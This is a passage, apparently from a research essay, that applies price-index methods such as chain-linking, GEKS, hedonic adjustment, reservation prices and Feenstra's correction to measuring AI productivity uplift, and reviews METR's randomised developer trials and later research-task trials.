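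| Measure | Tool arrives | Tool goes away | Chained result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old-task uplift | 8/6 = 1.33 | 8/12 = 0.67 | 0.89 |
| New-task uplift | 12/8 = 1.50 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 1.125 |
| Fisher average | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1 |

The last day is identical to the first, so the correct result is 1. The old-task chain shows a loss of 11 percent because it weights the tool's arrival by four pull requests and its removal by eight. The new-task chain reverses these weights and shows a gain of 12.5 percent. These false changes are called chain drift, which Bialek defines for prices as the amount by which an index differs from 1 once prices have returned to their starting level.

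The same errors would arise if a team that already has AI lost access for a while and then got it back, and they would compound with each interruption. After twelve interruptions, the old-task chain would stand at 0.24 and the new-task chain at 4.11, even though the team would be working exactly as it did at the start. The true value would still lie between the two, but the range would be too wide to give a useful estimate.

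The Fisher average doesn't drift in this example because the engineer adjusts immediately and fully. But it too can drift if people work ahead. For example, the engineer might have the tool only on Tuesday and rush through pull requests that day, leaving almost none for Wednesday.

| Day | Hours per pull request | Documents | Pull requests | Chained Fisher | GEKS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
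| Tuesday | ½ | 2 | 12 | 1.53 | 1.49 |
| Wednesday | 1 | 7 | 1 | 1.12 | 1.03 |
| Thursday | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1.12 | 1.00 |

By Thursday everything is back to normal, but the chained Fisher index still shows a 12 percent gain. The index gave too little weight to the loss of the tool because the engineer hardly needed it on Wednesday.

Price statisticians discovered how large this drift can get when supermarkets began giving them checkout records, where shoppers stocking up during sales causes the same problem. Ivancic, Diewert and Fox (2011), in *Scanner data, time aggregation and the construction of price indexes*, studied 19 categories of supermarket goods and varied the length of the periods they compared. With a chained Fisher-type index, this altered the estimated price change by 0.28 to 29.73 percent, depending on the category. With a cruder formula, the difference ranged from 14.88 to 46,463.71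 percent. Drift remained with monthly periods and, in some categories, even with quarterly ones. An AI company that chained daily figures from minute-by-minute logs of its agents' work would probably have the same problem.

### Comparing every period with every other

The standard remedy is a multilateral index, which uses many periods at once. The best-known method, GEKS, is named after the statisticians Gini, Eltető, Köves and Szulc. To compare Monday with Thursday, it calculates the Fisher index directly, by way of Tuesday, and by way of Wednesday, then takes the geometric mean of the results, counting the direct one twice. The comparison between any two periods is then the same whichever periods the chain passes through. In the table above, GEKS returns Thursday's figure to exactly 1. It also moves Tuesday's from 1.53 to 1.49, because it spreads the inconsistency over the whole week.

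Fox, Levell and O'Connell (2022) point out that adding a new period to a GEKS index can change earlier results, which is awkward for a consumer price index that the statistical agency is not allowed to revise. Agencies can calculate GEKS over a limited window, such as the last two years, and join each new window to the old series. This brings back some drift, but not explosive drift. A research group could revise its past figures, but a company that has promised to act when its uplift passes a threshold would need to decide which version of the figures counts.

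A harder problem for AI research is that distant periods have few tasks in common. Fox, Levell and O'Connell (2023) describe a similar dilemma in supermarkets, where products come and go so quickly that a fixed basket soon stops representing what people buy, while a chained one drifts. When GEKS compares two periods directly, it normally relies on items that exist in both. A direct comparison between 2024 and 2026 might therefore rest on a few tasks that AI has barely affected, yet standard GEKS gives it the same weight as a comparison between neighbouring quarters.

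*Imputation CCDI Index Revisited* (2019) notes that Diewert has advocated an alternative called similarity linking. It links each period to the most similar earlier period, which may not be the one just before it. A team that got its AI tools back after an interruption would compare the new quarter with its last normal quarter, so the chain would skip the interruption.

### Why the parts stop adding up

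With a single base year, consumption, investment, government spending and net exports add up to real GDP. With a chained index they don't, because the total reflects many years' prices while each part is still in the prices of one year. Whelan shows how easily this misleads people. Subtracting computer output from chained GDP understates growth in the rest of the economy, putting it at only 2.1 percent a year in 1996–98, compared with 3.8 percent for the whole economy.

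For the engineer whose time per pull request fell from five hours to one, the new day's four documents count as 4 hours at the original times, and its four pull requests count as 20. The chained Fisher index puts the day's total output at 2.24 times the old 8 hours, or 17.9 hours, which is less than the 20 hours for coding alone.

A company that published a chained total could therefore not calculate coding's share of it by dividing coding output by the total, but it could still report how much coding contributed to growth. One approximation Whelan recommends is the Törnqvist index, which weights each part's growth rate by its average share of spending over the two periods. For research, shares of working time can replace shares of spending. The engineer spends half the day coding in both periods, and pull requests grow fivefold while documents stay the same, so coding accounts for all of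 the growth.

### What a research group would have to record

Cunningham and Whitfill's formulas use the hours and quantities of every task, but a group can get by with less. For each link it needs each task's share of working time in both quarters, *s*⁰ and *s*¹, and the ratio of the task's old hours to its new ones:

old-task uplift = 1 ÷ Σ *s*⁰(*t*¹/*t*⁰)

new-task uplift = Σ *s*¹(*t*⁰/*t*¹)

The time shares are the easier part. METR already asks survey respondents how they divide their working time among activities and how much they use AI for each.

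If a group calculates each ratio by only comparing this quarter's hours with last quarter's, it will credit AI with the effects of more experienced staff, tidier code and faster machines. To isolate the effect of AI, people would have to do similar tasks with both the old and new tools in the same quarter, preferably with tasks assigned to tools at random. The group would have to keep last quarter's model available, but nobody would have to work without AI altogether, which many of METR's developers were unwilling to do for some tasks.

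Each quarter, the group would therefore need to collect:

- a list of tasks, with definitions that stay the same across the link, and the share of people's time that each one takes, including time spent instructing AI, reviewing its work and repairing it;
- times for a sample of each task with last quarter's tools and with the current ones;
- the same pair of times for tasks that people have just started or given up, which means building a few dashboards with the old tools and doing a few abandoned jobs with the new ones;
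- samples of the results, so that someone can check that a task still produces work of the same quality;
- dates when people lost or regained access to a tool.

A task that nobody could have done with last quarter's tools has no earlier completion time, and chaining can't supply one. Economists have separate methods for goods with no earlier price.

Small errors also compound if they go in the same direction. If staff overestimated the improvement by 5 percent every quarter, the chained uplift would be about 80 percent too high after three years. A group could look for this by comparing its current tools directly with those from a year earlier, on tasks people did in both years, and checking the result against the product of the four quarterly links.

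## Quality change and new goods: hedonic adjustment and the disputes over it

Chain-linking can't value a job that no earlier tool could do, and it mismeasures a task whose results have improved. Price statisticians face the same two problems when shops start selling something new and when computers get faster. Economists have methods for both, but have argued for decades about how far to trust the answers.

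### Matched models

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles the American consumer price index (CPI), sends data collectors back to the same shops to record the prices of the same goods. It then divides each item's new price by its old one and averages the ratios. This method, called a matched-model index, keeps differences in quality out of the figures as long as the shop keeps selling the item.

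When a shop stops selling an item, the price collector picks a replacement, which may be better or worse. *A Reconsideration of Hedonic Price Indexes with an Application to PC's* (Pakes, 2003) describes the usual ways of dealing with this. If both items were on sale for a while, the Bureau of Labor Statistics follows the old one's price up to the switch and the new one's price afterwards. Otherwise it assumes either that the quality-adjusted price stayed the same, or that it changed by the average for items that stayed on sale. None of these methods records a gain for people who switch because the new item is better value.

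*Sources of Bias and Solutions to Bias in the CPI* (Hausman, 2002) gives the example of Windows 95, which replaced the combination of MS-DOS and Windows 3.1. Most buyers chose it although they could have kept buying the older pair for less, so they presumably thought it was worth the extra money. The Bureau's procedure would have shown no improvement.

Leaving out the vanished items also biases the average. Shops often drop a model because something better has made it poor value, so the dropped models tend to be the ones whose worth fell most. The average then covers the models that held their price. In Pakes's data on personal computers from 1995 to 1999, only 8 to 23 percent of the machines on sale one year were still on sale the next.

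A research group that timed only the tasks that recur unchanged every quarter would have a similar problem. Those are probably the tasks that AI has changed least, so the group would tend to underestimate uplift.

### Hedonic regression

The main alternative is to treat a product as a bundle of measurable characteristics. Andrew Court introduced the idea in 1939 and Zvi Griliches revived it in 1961. A statistician collects the prices and specifications of many models on sale in the same year and estimates how price varies with the specifications. With two characteristics, the equation for a computer might be

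ln(price) = *a* + *b* ln(speed) + *c* ln(memory) + error

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If speed rises by 1 percent and memory stays the same, the expected price rises by about *b* percent.

Suppose that last year's data give 0.6 for *b* and 0.3 for *c*, and that a certain computer cost $2,000. This year its maker has replaced it with a $2,200 model that has twice the speed and memory. By last year's equation, the new model would have cost 2,000 × 2<sup>0.6</sup> × 2<sup>0.3</sup>, or about $3,730. After this calculation, called hedonic adjustment, the price of a computer of the same quality has fallen by 41 percent, although the list price rose by 10 percent.

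The Bureau of Economic Analysis brought the method into the American national accounts at the end of 1985, with a computer price index it had developed with IBM. Until then the Bureau had assumed that computer prices never changed. For processors, the main characteristics in the new index were speed and memory, as in the example. The index fell steeply year after year, which later distorted GDP at fixed prices.

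Pakes shows how much the choice of method can matter. His hedonic indices for personal computers fell by 15 to 19 percent a year, while the matched-model indices hardly moved. In an earlier version of the study, one commonly used matched-model index was negatively correlated with the hedonic one.

### Coefficients are not values

Pakes argues that *b*, the coefficient on speed, cannot be read simply as what buyers think extra speed is worth, because a machine's price is the cost of making it plus a mark-up that depends on what competitors are selling. When a faster chip arrives, the makers of the machines that used to be fastest lose that advantage and have to cut prices. This changes *b* even if buyers care about speed as much as before.

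His own estimates illustrate this. The equation needed both speed and speed squared, and the two coefficients swapped signs from year to year. Some other coefficients appeared to have the wrong sign, as if people paid less for a better machine. The whole relationship shifted in 1998, when the Pentium II processor came to dominate the market.

Pakes nevertheless defends the hedonic index, with an argument much like the one Konüs used. If someone who bought a particular machine last year is compensated for the change in its estimated price, they can buy the same machine again and have as much left over as before, and they may prefer one of the new machines. The compensation is therefore at least as much as they need, so the index is an upper limit on the rise in their cost of living. If the old machine is no longer on sale, the argument requires further assumptions, such as that shops sell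 something at least as good in every respect. The argument depends on accurate price predictions but doesn't require interpreting the coefficients. The predictions were robust in Pakes's data, where the index was nearly the same whichever characteristics he included.

The true figure may be far below that limit, as Pakes warns. The first laptop buyers included people who would have paid much more than the asking price for a portable computer, and a hedonic index leaves out their gain. Hausman thinks this omission invalidates the index. He argues that no method that uses only prices can measure the benefit of better products, because measuring it requires data on how much more of them people buy.

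### Reservation prices

A new product has no earlier price to adjust. In 1940, the economist John Hicks proposed that statisticians use the price at which people would have bought none of it, which economists call the reservation price or virtual price. Rothbarth formalized the idea mathematically the following year. Before the product exists, people buy none of it, just as they would if it were offered at its reservation price. Its arrival then counts as a price cut from the reservation price to the actual one.

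The researcher with the sixteen dashboards had a reservation price of two hours, the time above which no dashboard would have been worth building. This gave a gain of 12 hours on top of the 40-hour week, so the week with AI is worth as much as 52 hours of experiments at 8 hours each, or 6.5 experiments. The researcher managed four before AI, so value uplift is 1.63. The table illustrates how value uplift depends on the reservation price, assuming the number of dashboards falls steadily from sixteen at half an hour each to none at the reservation price.

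| Most hours the researcher would spend on a dashboard | Gain from dashboards, in hours | Value uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 12 | 1.63 |
| 4 | 28 | 2.13 |

A record of the researcher's time before and after AI would be identical in all three cases.

### The dispute over Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios

The best-known attempt to estimate a reservation price is Hausman's (1996) study of Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition*. General Mills launched the cereal in 1989, when it already sold plain and Honey-Nut Cheerios. Hausman chose it because many economists would doubt that a third variety added anything.

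Hausman used supermarket checkout records from seven American cities over 137 weeks to estimate demand for family, adult and children's cereals, and for each brand within its group. He estimated demand for cereal as a whole from sixteen years of national monthly data. He also estimated from the data how closely each pair of brands in a group substituted for each other. Then he extended the demand curve for Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios up to the price at which nobody would buy them.

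His best estimate of that price was $7.14 a pound, about twice the actual average of $3.48. The estimate was imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval that reached down to $4.75. Prices in the data varied by around 50 percent but never came near $7, so the top of the demand curve is an extrapolation. He measured the benefit to American consumers as the area under the curve and above the actual price, which came to $78.1 million a year, or about 31 cents each.

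Hausman then extended his estimate to all cereal brands less than ten years old, which made up about a quarter of sales. If they were all like the one he studied, leaving them out would make the cereal part of the CPI about 25 percent too high. He reduced this to about 20 percent because a company with a new brand can charge more for its older ones, since some of the customers lost to the higher prices will buy the new brand instead.

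Timothy Bresnahan, a Stanford economist who co-edited the book containing the study, was not convinced. In a comment printed with Hausman's chapter, he mainly criticized how Hausman separated the effect of price on demand from the effect of demand on price. Shops may charge more when a brand is popular, which makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. Hausman therefore relied on price changes that several cities shared, and assumed that these came from costs. But a national advertising campaign or a craze could raise both demand and prices everywhere at once. The method would then underestimate buyers' sensitivity to price, making the estimated demand curve too steep and the reservation price too high.

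Bresnahan also rejected the adjustment for General Mills' other brands because it held competitors' prices fixed. Competitors would normally cut their prices in response to a new brand, which benefits consumers. So this error, unlike the first, probably made the gain look too small.

Hausman replied in 2002 with an argument he called the "invisible hand of imperfect competition". Launching a branded product usually costs $30 million to $100 million, most of which the company can't get back if the product fails, so companies launch only when they expect to earn the money back. They couldn't do so if buyers saw the new product as interchangeable with existing ones, because they could then charge hardly more than their costs. A company's willingness to launch is therefore evidence that buyers see the product as different. With a straight-line demand curve, the consumers' gain is exactly half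 the company's profit before launch costs, and other common curves give more. So consumers can expect to gain at least half of what the launch cost.

This is a good argument that new brands have value, but it doesn't support Hausman's cereal estimate. Half of $30 million to $100 million is $15 million to $50 million over the whole life of a brand, whereas Hausman's figure was $78.1 million a year. The argument also doesn't address advertising. In *Measurement of Consumer Welfare*, a lecture on these methods, Nevo (2012) observes that most economists find Hausman's numbers too high, but then asks whether they are.

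Hausman also offers a more cautious calculation that doesn't require extrapolating to the top of the demand curve. If the curve has the usual shape, flattening as the price falls, it lies above a straight line that touches it at today's price. Consumers' gain is then at least half their spending on the product, divided by the price elasticity of demand (the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent). For the cereal, this calculation put the reservation price at $5.55 to $5.94, still well above the actual price.

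The same formula works for hours. The researcher spends 8 hours a week on dashboards, and in the example a 1 percent increase in the time each dashboard takes reduces the number of dashboards by a third of a percent. Half of 8 hours, divided by one third, is 12 hours a week. This matches the earlier answer exactly because the example assumes a straight-line demand curve.

### Light, telephones and the Boskin Commission

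When a product provides a service that statisticians can measure directly, they can compare the cost of the service and ignore the product. Nordhaus (1996) did this for artificial light, which is the same whether it comes from a candle or a bulb. He estimated how much light each technology produced and what it cost, as far back as Babylonian times.

Human Progress' *Lighting costs near nothing now* gives Nordhaus's figures of 0.1 lumens per watt for a whale-wax candle and 68 for a compact fluorescent bulb in 1992. Nordhaus also expressed the price of light in hours of labour. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, 60 hours of work a year once paid for a single candle burning for two hours and twenty minutes each evening.

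Traditional price indices overstated the rise in the price of light by a factor of between 900 and 1,600 from about 1800 onwards. They followed the prices of candles, lamp oil, gas and electricity, but missed most of the gain each time people switched from one to the next. Spread over nearly two centuries, the error is less than 4 percent a year, too small to notice in any single year. *Seven centuries of energy services*, a history of lighting in the United Kingdom, also finds that the price of light fell greatly, to less than one three-thousandth of its 1800 level by 2000.

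Light is an extreme case, and its quality is unusually easy to measure. Mobile phones provide other evidence. They went on sale in the United States in 1983, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics did not include them in the CPI until 1998, when more than 55 million Americans had one. Hausman, in *New Products and Price Indices*, calculates that the CPI missed about half of the fall in mobile phone prices as a result, and would have missed only a quarter if the Bureau had included them in 1988. Because of the delay, the official index for telecommunications services rose by 1.1 percent a year, when he estimates it should have fallen by 0.8 percent. A research group has the same reason to start timing new tasks as soon as they appear, since much of the speedup may come in the first few months.

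The size of the error across the whole CPI became a political question in the 1990s, because the index determines yearly increases in American pensions and tax thresholds. The US Senate appointed a commission under the economist Michael Boskin, and its report, *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996), concluded that the CPI overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year. The report attributed 0.6 points of this to quality change and new products. An article in the IMF's magazine (1997) reported that ten more years of such a bias would add $650 billion to the national debt.

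Critics doubted the 0.6 in particular, because much of it rested on the commissioners' product-by-product judgement. An article in The New York Review of Books pointed to a study, which the Commission had not mentioned, of the Bureau's existing adjustments for quality. By the article's extrapolation, these adjustments had already lowered measured inflation in 1995 from 4.7 percent to 2.5 percent. Further correction may still have been needed, but when the existing adjustments add up to 2.2 points, modest errors in them could cancel the Commission's 0.6 or double it.

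Boskin and colleagues (1998) answered that they saw no reason to change their estimate. The Bureau extended hedonic methods to more products, but official statisticians remained wary of reservation prices. In 2002 the Committee on National Statistics, which had reviewed the CPI at the Bureau's request, recommended that the Bureau keep excluding the benefit of new goods from the index. According to Hausman, the committee cited Bresnahan's doubts in support.

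### Feenstra's correction

Robert Feenstra published a method in 1994 that needs no separate demand curve for each new product. It uses the share of spending that goes to new products, and a single elasticity of substitution between all the products in a group. Put in terms of research time, with ε for the elasticity, it is

corrected uplift = uplift on continuing tasks × (λ⁰ ÷ λ¹)<sup>1/(ε − 1)</sup>

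Continuing tasks are those that exist in both periods. They took a share λ⁰ of people's time in the first period and take a share λ¹ in the second. If no tasks have disappeared, λ⁰ is 1.

If a new task attracts a lot of time, people must find it valuable compared with the alternatives. How valuable depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If the new task is a close substitute for the old ones, a slight advantage is enough to draw people to it, so even a large share of time indicates only a small gain. A poor substitute has to be much more valuable to attract the same share.

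Nobody has applied this to AI research with real data, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose 40 percent of a team's time now goes to tasks that did not exist before, so λ¹ is 0.6. For the last column, suppose also that the team used to spend 20 percent of its time on tasks that have since disappeared, so λ⁰ is 0.8.

| Elasticity | Multiply measured uplift by | The same, with 20% of old time on vanished tasks |
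|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.11 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 1.29 | 1.15 |
| 1.5 | 2.78 | 1.78 |

If no tasks have disappeared, an uplift of 1.5 on the continuing tasks would become 1.66, 1.94 or 4.17. At an elasticity of 1.25, which the hypothetical team's move into coding implied earlier, the correction would multiply the uplift by 7.7. So the correction is most sensitive to the elasticity in the range where people are least sure of it.

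The formula breaks down at an elasticity of 1 because the exponent requires dividing by zero. At an elasticity of 1 or below, every task is indispensable, so a team without the new tasks would have produced nothing, and adding them would be an infinite improvement. But the team did produce research before AI. Putting an elasticity below 1 into the formula gives a multiplier below 1, which would mean that being able to do more tasks made the team less productive. If the new tasks are complements to the old ones, researchers have to estimate their value in another way.

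Even when the elasticity is above 1, the formula implies that people would do at least a little of any task, however long it took. This makes the reservation price infinite, which is hard to reconcile with a researcher who built no dashboards when they took 10 hours. When Hausman estimated the value of Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios with a model of this type, he got an elasticity of 2.13 and a benefit about three times as large as before. He attributes the larger estimate to the single elasticity, which makes the cereal no more similar to Honey-Nut Cheerios than to Shredded Wheat.

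A related problem is deciding what counts as a new task. Nevo uses an old example in which half of commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company paints some of its buses blue, and the bus passengers divide evenly between the two colours. Nobody is better off, but a quarter of all commuters now take a blue bus. If blue buses are counted as a new good, Feenstra's formula with an elasticity of 3 gives a gain of 15 percent. A team that renamed part of its ordinary debugging would measure a similar false gain.

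Broda and Weinstein applied a more elaborate version of Feenstra's approach to a large sector of the American economy. They found that counting the arrival and disappearance of products lowered measured inflation by 0.8 percentage points a year, compared with the Boskin Commission's 0.6. Given Hausman's result with the cereal, some of the difference may come from the method.

One clear advantage of the correction for measuring AI research is that it weights a new task by the time it takes now. The engineer who spent half an hour of an eight-hour day on a project that would have taken 100 hours by hand had a new-task uplift of about 14. That half hour is a sixteenth of the day, so Feenstra's formula with an elasticity of 3 adds only 3 percent. The drawback is that a brilliant new analysis would add the same 3 percent if it also took half an hour.

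### Pricing a research result

Hedonic adjustment would need measurable characteristics of research results. For an experiment, these might include the number of settings compared, how many times each one is repeated, and the size of the model used. For a change to the training method, the obvious characteristic is how much it improves the model, and capability scores are one possible measure of that.

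Suppose a group finds from its pre-AI records that the hours an experiment took rose with the number of settings to the power 0.5 and with the number of repeats to the power 0.2. An experiment used to take 10 hours and now takes 8, but it now has four times as many settings and four times as many repeats. With the old tools, today's experiment would have taken 10 × 4<sup>0.7</sup>, or about 26 hours. The speedup is 3.3 after adjusting for quality, compared with 1.25 without the adjustment.

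But the 3.3 figure is calculated by valuing the extra repeats at the hours they would have taken before AI, and nobody was willing to spend those hours. Shoppers who pay more for a computer with extra memory show that they think the memory is worth the price, whereas researchers who add repeats when AI makes them almost effortless show only that the repeats are worth more than nothing. A regression on hours therefore describes new-task uplift better, but it has the same tendency to exaggerate and still doesn't measure value.

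Research managers could supply the values by saying how many hours of a colleague's time they would give up for a particular result, or for a more reliable version of it. A company's allocation of computing power may be better evidence, because a manager who gives computing power to one project has to refuse it to another. Neither is a market price. A manager's choices depend on what they expect to work, and a rival company with different plans might value the same result differently.

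For entirely new tasks, the missing number is the reservation price in hours, which is how long a task would have to take before researchers stopped doing it. Researchers could report this themselves, but an experiment would be more reliable. Hausman could estimate a demand curve because supermarket prices go up and down with promotions. A company could create similar variation by making its AI tools a little slower for some randomly chosen researchers, then count how many fewer dashboards they build. This would show how demand responds near today's task times, which is all that the cautious version of Hausman's method requires. It would provide little evidence about what researchers would do if the task took ten times as long.

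That is why the same record can fit either a great gain or a Cadillac task. Suppose two tasks each took 10 hours before AI and now take half an hour, and researchers went from never doing them to doing each 16 times a week. One is a chart that people would stop making if it took an hour. The other is a check for a subtle error in the training data, which they would keep doing if it took up to seven hours. By the straight-line calculation, the chart is worth 4 hours a week and the check 52. If the check had been impossible before AI, there would be no old time to set an upper limit on its value.

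Hausman's reply to Bresnahan doesn't help tell these two tasks apart. A company that spends $30 million launching a cereal has good reason to think people will want it, but a researcher may try a new chart without much reason to think it will be useful, because it takes only half an hour.

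## Controlled experiments on developers with and without AI

Old-task and new-task uplift both depend on how long the same task takes with and without AI. The most direct way to measure this is a randomised trial, in which people may use AI on a random selection of their tasks but not on the rest. METR has run two such trials with software developers. The first found that AI slowed them down. By the time of the second, so many developers disliked working without AI that METR no longer trusted the method.

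### The early-2025 trial

Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. Between February and June 2025, the developers completed 246 tasks, which took an average of two hours each.

Each developer listed real issues in the project, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on each issue. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long each issue took, including the time spent on changes reviewers requested.

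Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent longer. That is an uplift of 1/1.19, or 0.84. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Experts in economics and machine learning, who knew the design but not the result, had predicted cuts of 39 and 38 percent respectively.

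The raw averages differed by even more, 34 percent, but by chance the AI group had received slightly harder tasks. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with the developers' own forecasts:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise, and β gives the proportional effect on time.

The researchers also tested other explanations. The slowdown was 25 percent when measured from screen recordings and 24 percent when measured from self-reported times on the same tasks. Developers used AI when it wasn't allowed on only 3 of 54 recorded tasks. The evidence pointed to five causes: developers knew their own projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the models lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, much of the AI's output was unreliable, and developers were too optimistic about AI. Developers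 accepted fewer than 44 percent of Cursor's suggestions. Even so, 69 percent kept using Cursor after the trial, and some said that working with AI took less effort.

Sixteen developers are too few to say much about who benefits. The only one who seemed to have more than 50 hours' experience with Cursor was about 25 percent faster with AI, which suggested that practice might help. After publication, a second developer, who had been slower with AI, reported having had more than 100 hours. Counting both, the estimated speedup for experienced users is roughly zero.

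The evidence for the main result is not overwhelming either. METR's interval implies a p-value of about 0.03, meaning that if AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3 percent of the time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards, requires a p-value below 0.005 to claim a new causal effect.

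### The late-2025 follow-up

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who came from more varied projects, some of them smaller and newer. By then, many developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole task. METR now paid developers $50 an hour. The developers contributed more than 800 tasks, and METR published the results in February 2026.

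| Trial and group | Change in time when AI is allowed | 95% interval | As an uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both later intervals are consistent with AI having no effect. METR thinks AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but it bases this on conversations with them. It regards the trial's data as "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

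The main reason is that some developers and tasks never entered the trial. More developers than before said they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but would take them 20. METR thinks the lower pay probably made this worse. Some participants also failed to finish tasks once they learned they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks.

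Agents made task times harder to interpret. Suppose a developer starts agents on two tasks, switches between them, and finishes both after two hours. If each task would have taken two hours without AI and the developer reports two hours for each, the trial shows no speedup, although the developer has done four hours' work in two. Some participants also said that the quality of their finished work depended on whether they had AI, for instance because they chose to write different amounts of tests or documentation.

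METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February calls the method "now unreliable". METR's next *Progress Report* (2026), for March to June, lists a survey, observational evidence and economic modelling on AI's effect on software and research work, but no new randomised trial.

### Which basket a trial measures

Developers list their tasks before randomization, so AI can't change which tasks the trial compares. The trial estimates how much longer this fixed set of tasks takes without AI than with it. Whether this estimate is closer to old-task or new-task uplift depends on how developers drew up the list.

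The tasks in METR's early 2025 study were close to the mix of work developers did before AI changed it. Developers told METR that these were ordinary issues they would have worked on anyway, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. But METR asked them to split up any issue that would take longer than two hours, and the study's task list left out reviewing other people's code and discussing designs.

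The figure of 0.84 can't serve as a lower bound on the gain in value, though. Developers were free not to use AI, so they must have misjudged its effect or cared about something besides speed, such as making their work easier.

By late 2025, some developers told METR that they were attempting different types of tasks with agents, choosing ones that suited AI. Their task lists were moving towards a new basket of tasks, but lacked many of those that AI sped up most. For the ten returning developers, the ratio of 1.45 (1.22 divided by 0.84) doesn't measure how much the tools improved over the year, because 1.22 roughly reflects uplift on the old tasks and 0.84 reflects uplift on the incomplete new basket.

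The no-AI baseline is also changing. Becker and colleagues note that developers who rely on AI may lose some of their skill at working without it. If so, the same tools would produce a larger measured speedup in a 2026 trial than in a 2024 trial. The rules for the no-AI condition also differ between trials. METR let developers in that condition use ordinary search engines, some of which use AI internally.

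METR's regression also weights tasks differently from the index formulas. Old-task and new-task uplift compare total hours, so long tasks count for more. The regression averages the proportional change in each task, so a ten-minute task counts as much as a two-hour one. The researcher who ran four experiments and built sixteen dashboards had a new-task uplift of 5. Averaging the proportional changes would give 11.5, because dashboards are sixteen of the twenty tasks but take only a fifth of the week.

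### How selection lowers the estimate

Suppose ten developers each have ten tasks, and each task would take two hours without AI. For seven of the developers, AI makes no difference to five tasks, makes three tasks 1.5 times faster and makes two tasks eight times faster, so each developer's 20 hours of work takes 14.5 hours. The other three are AI enthusiasts who can each do their 20 hours of work in eight hours.

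| Who takes part and what they submit | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Uplift | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten developers, all tasks | 200 | 125.5 | 1.59 | 37% |
| The three enthusiasts decline | 140 | 101.5 | 1.38 | 28% |
| Three of the remaining seven also withhold their two fastest tasks | 128 | 100 | 1.28 | 22% |
| All seven withhold their two fastest tasks | 112 | 98 | 1.14 | 13% |

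In the third row, about the same share of developers withhold tasks as METR found, and the measured uplift already misses more than half of the true gain. Better tools can even lower the estimate. If AI also made the three middling tasks eight times faster, the true uplift for the seven developers would rise from 1.38 to 1.78. But if they then withheld all five tasks that AI speeds up, the measured uplift would fall from 1.14 to 1, because only tasks that AI doesn't help would remain.

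In the blog post *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) tried to estimate how much this matters in METR's data. AI cut task time by 6 percent across all participants, by 12 percent on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and by 25 percent for the developer who gained most. Assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled those that gained most, TFD estimated an overall saving of about 20 percent.

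This adjustment was meant to lean towards a large speedup, but it may still be too small, because it assumes that the missing tasks resemble the ones in the sample. The developer who avoided 20-hour tasks described savings of 90 percent. If tasks like that made up a fifth of the hours people would need without AI, and the rest matched the 6 percent in the data, the overall saving would be 23 percent even if no developers were missing. We can't tell from the trial how common such tasks are, because developers kept them out of it.

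METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on AI's effect on these developers' productivity. That is reasonable for time saved, but not necessarily for value. With a reservation price of two hours for a dashboard, the researcher's value uplift was 1.63. If the researcher withheld all sixteen dashboards from a trial, the measured uplift would be 1.25, which is too low. If the researcher submitted four dashboards along with the four experiments, it would be 80 hours divided by 34, or 2.35, which is too high even though most of the tasks with the greatest speedup were withheld.

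### Trials on research tasks in 2026

A smaller trial from June 2026 is closer to AI research. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked five people to reproduce results from 20 published papers, one result per paper. Some papers were from machine learning and others from the social sciences. Each person worked on ten papers, five with an agent running GPT-5.4 and five without any generative AI, not even the AI summaries in search engines. Two or three people tried each paper, for a total of 50 sessions.

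Sessions without AI lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it. The true ratio is probably higher, because five of the 25 sessions without AI reached the three-hour limit and none of those with AI did. If those five would have taken six hours each without the limit, the ratio would be about 2.4. In 19 of the 25 sessions with AI, the agent did everything after a person started it.

Since the researchers assigned the papers, nobody could withhold the ones where AI would help most. The basket contains only one long-established kind of task, so the result resembles an old-task uplift, but for a small part of research. Its p-value of 0.0018 is below the 0.005 threshold. However, all five participants co-wrote the study. They also had no independent record of the correct results, so the trial measured how fast people finished but not whether they were right.

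In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) found no measurable advantage from AI assistance when teams checked the reproducibility of social science studies. Teams with AI also detected fewer major errors. These results concern how well people did the checking, so they don't contradict evidence that AI saves time. But if people reproduce a result in half the time and miss more of its errors, the hours saved overstate the gain.

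*We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (November 2026) describes a 100-minute session in which twelve researchers did research tasks with AI. No one worked without AI for comparison, so the session gives no estimate of uplift. It does suggest that later trials of teams should record, among other things, the time people spend checking AI's work and combining it with their own.

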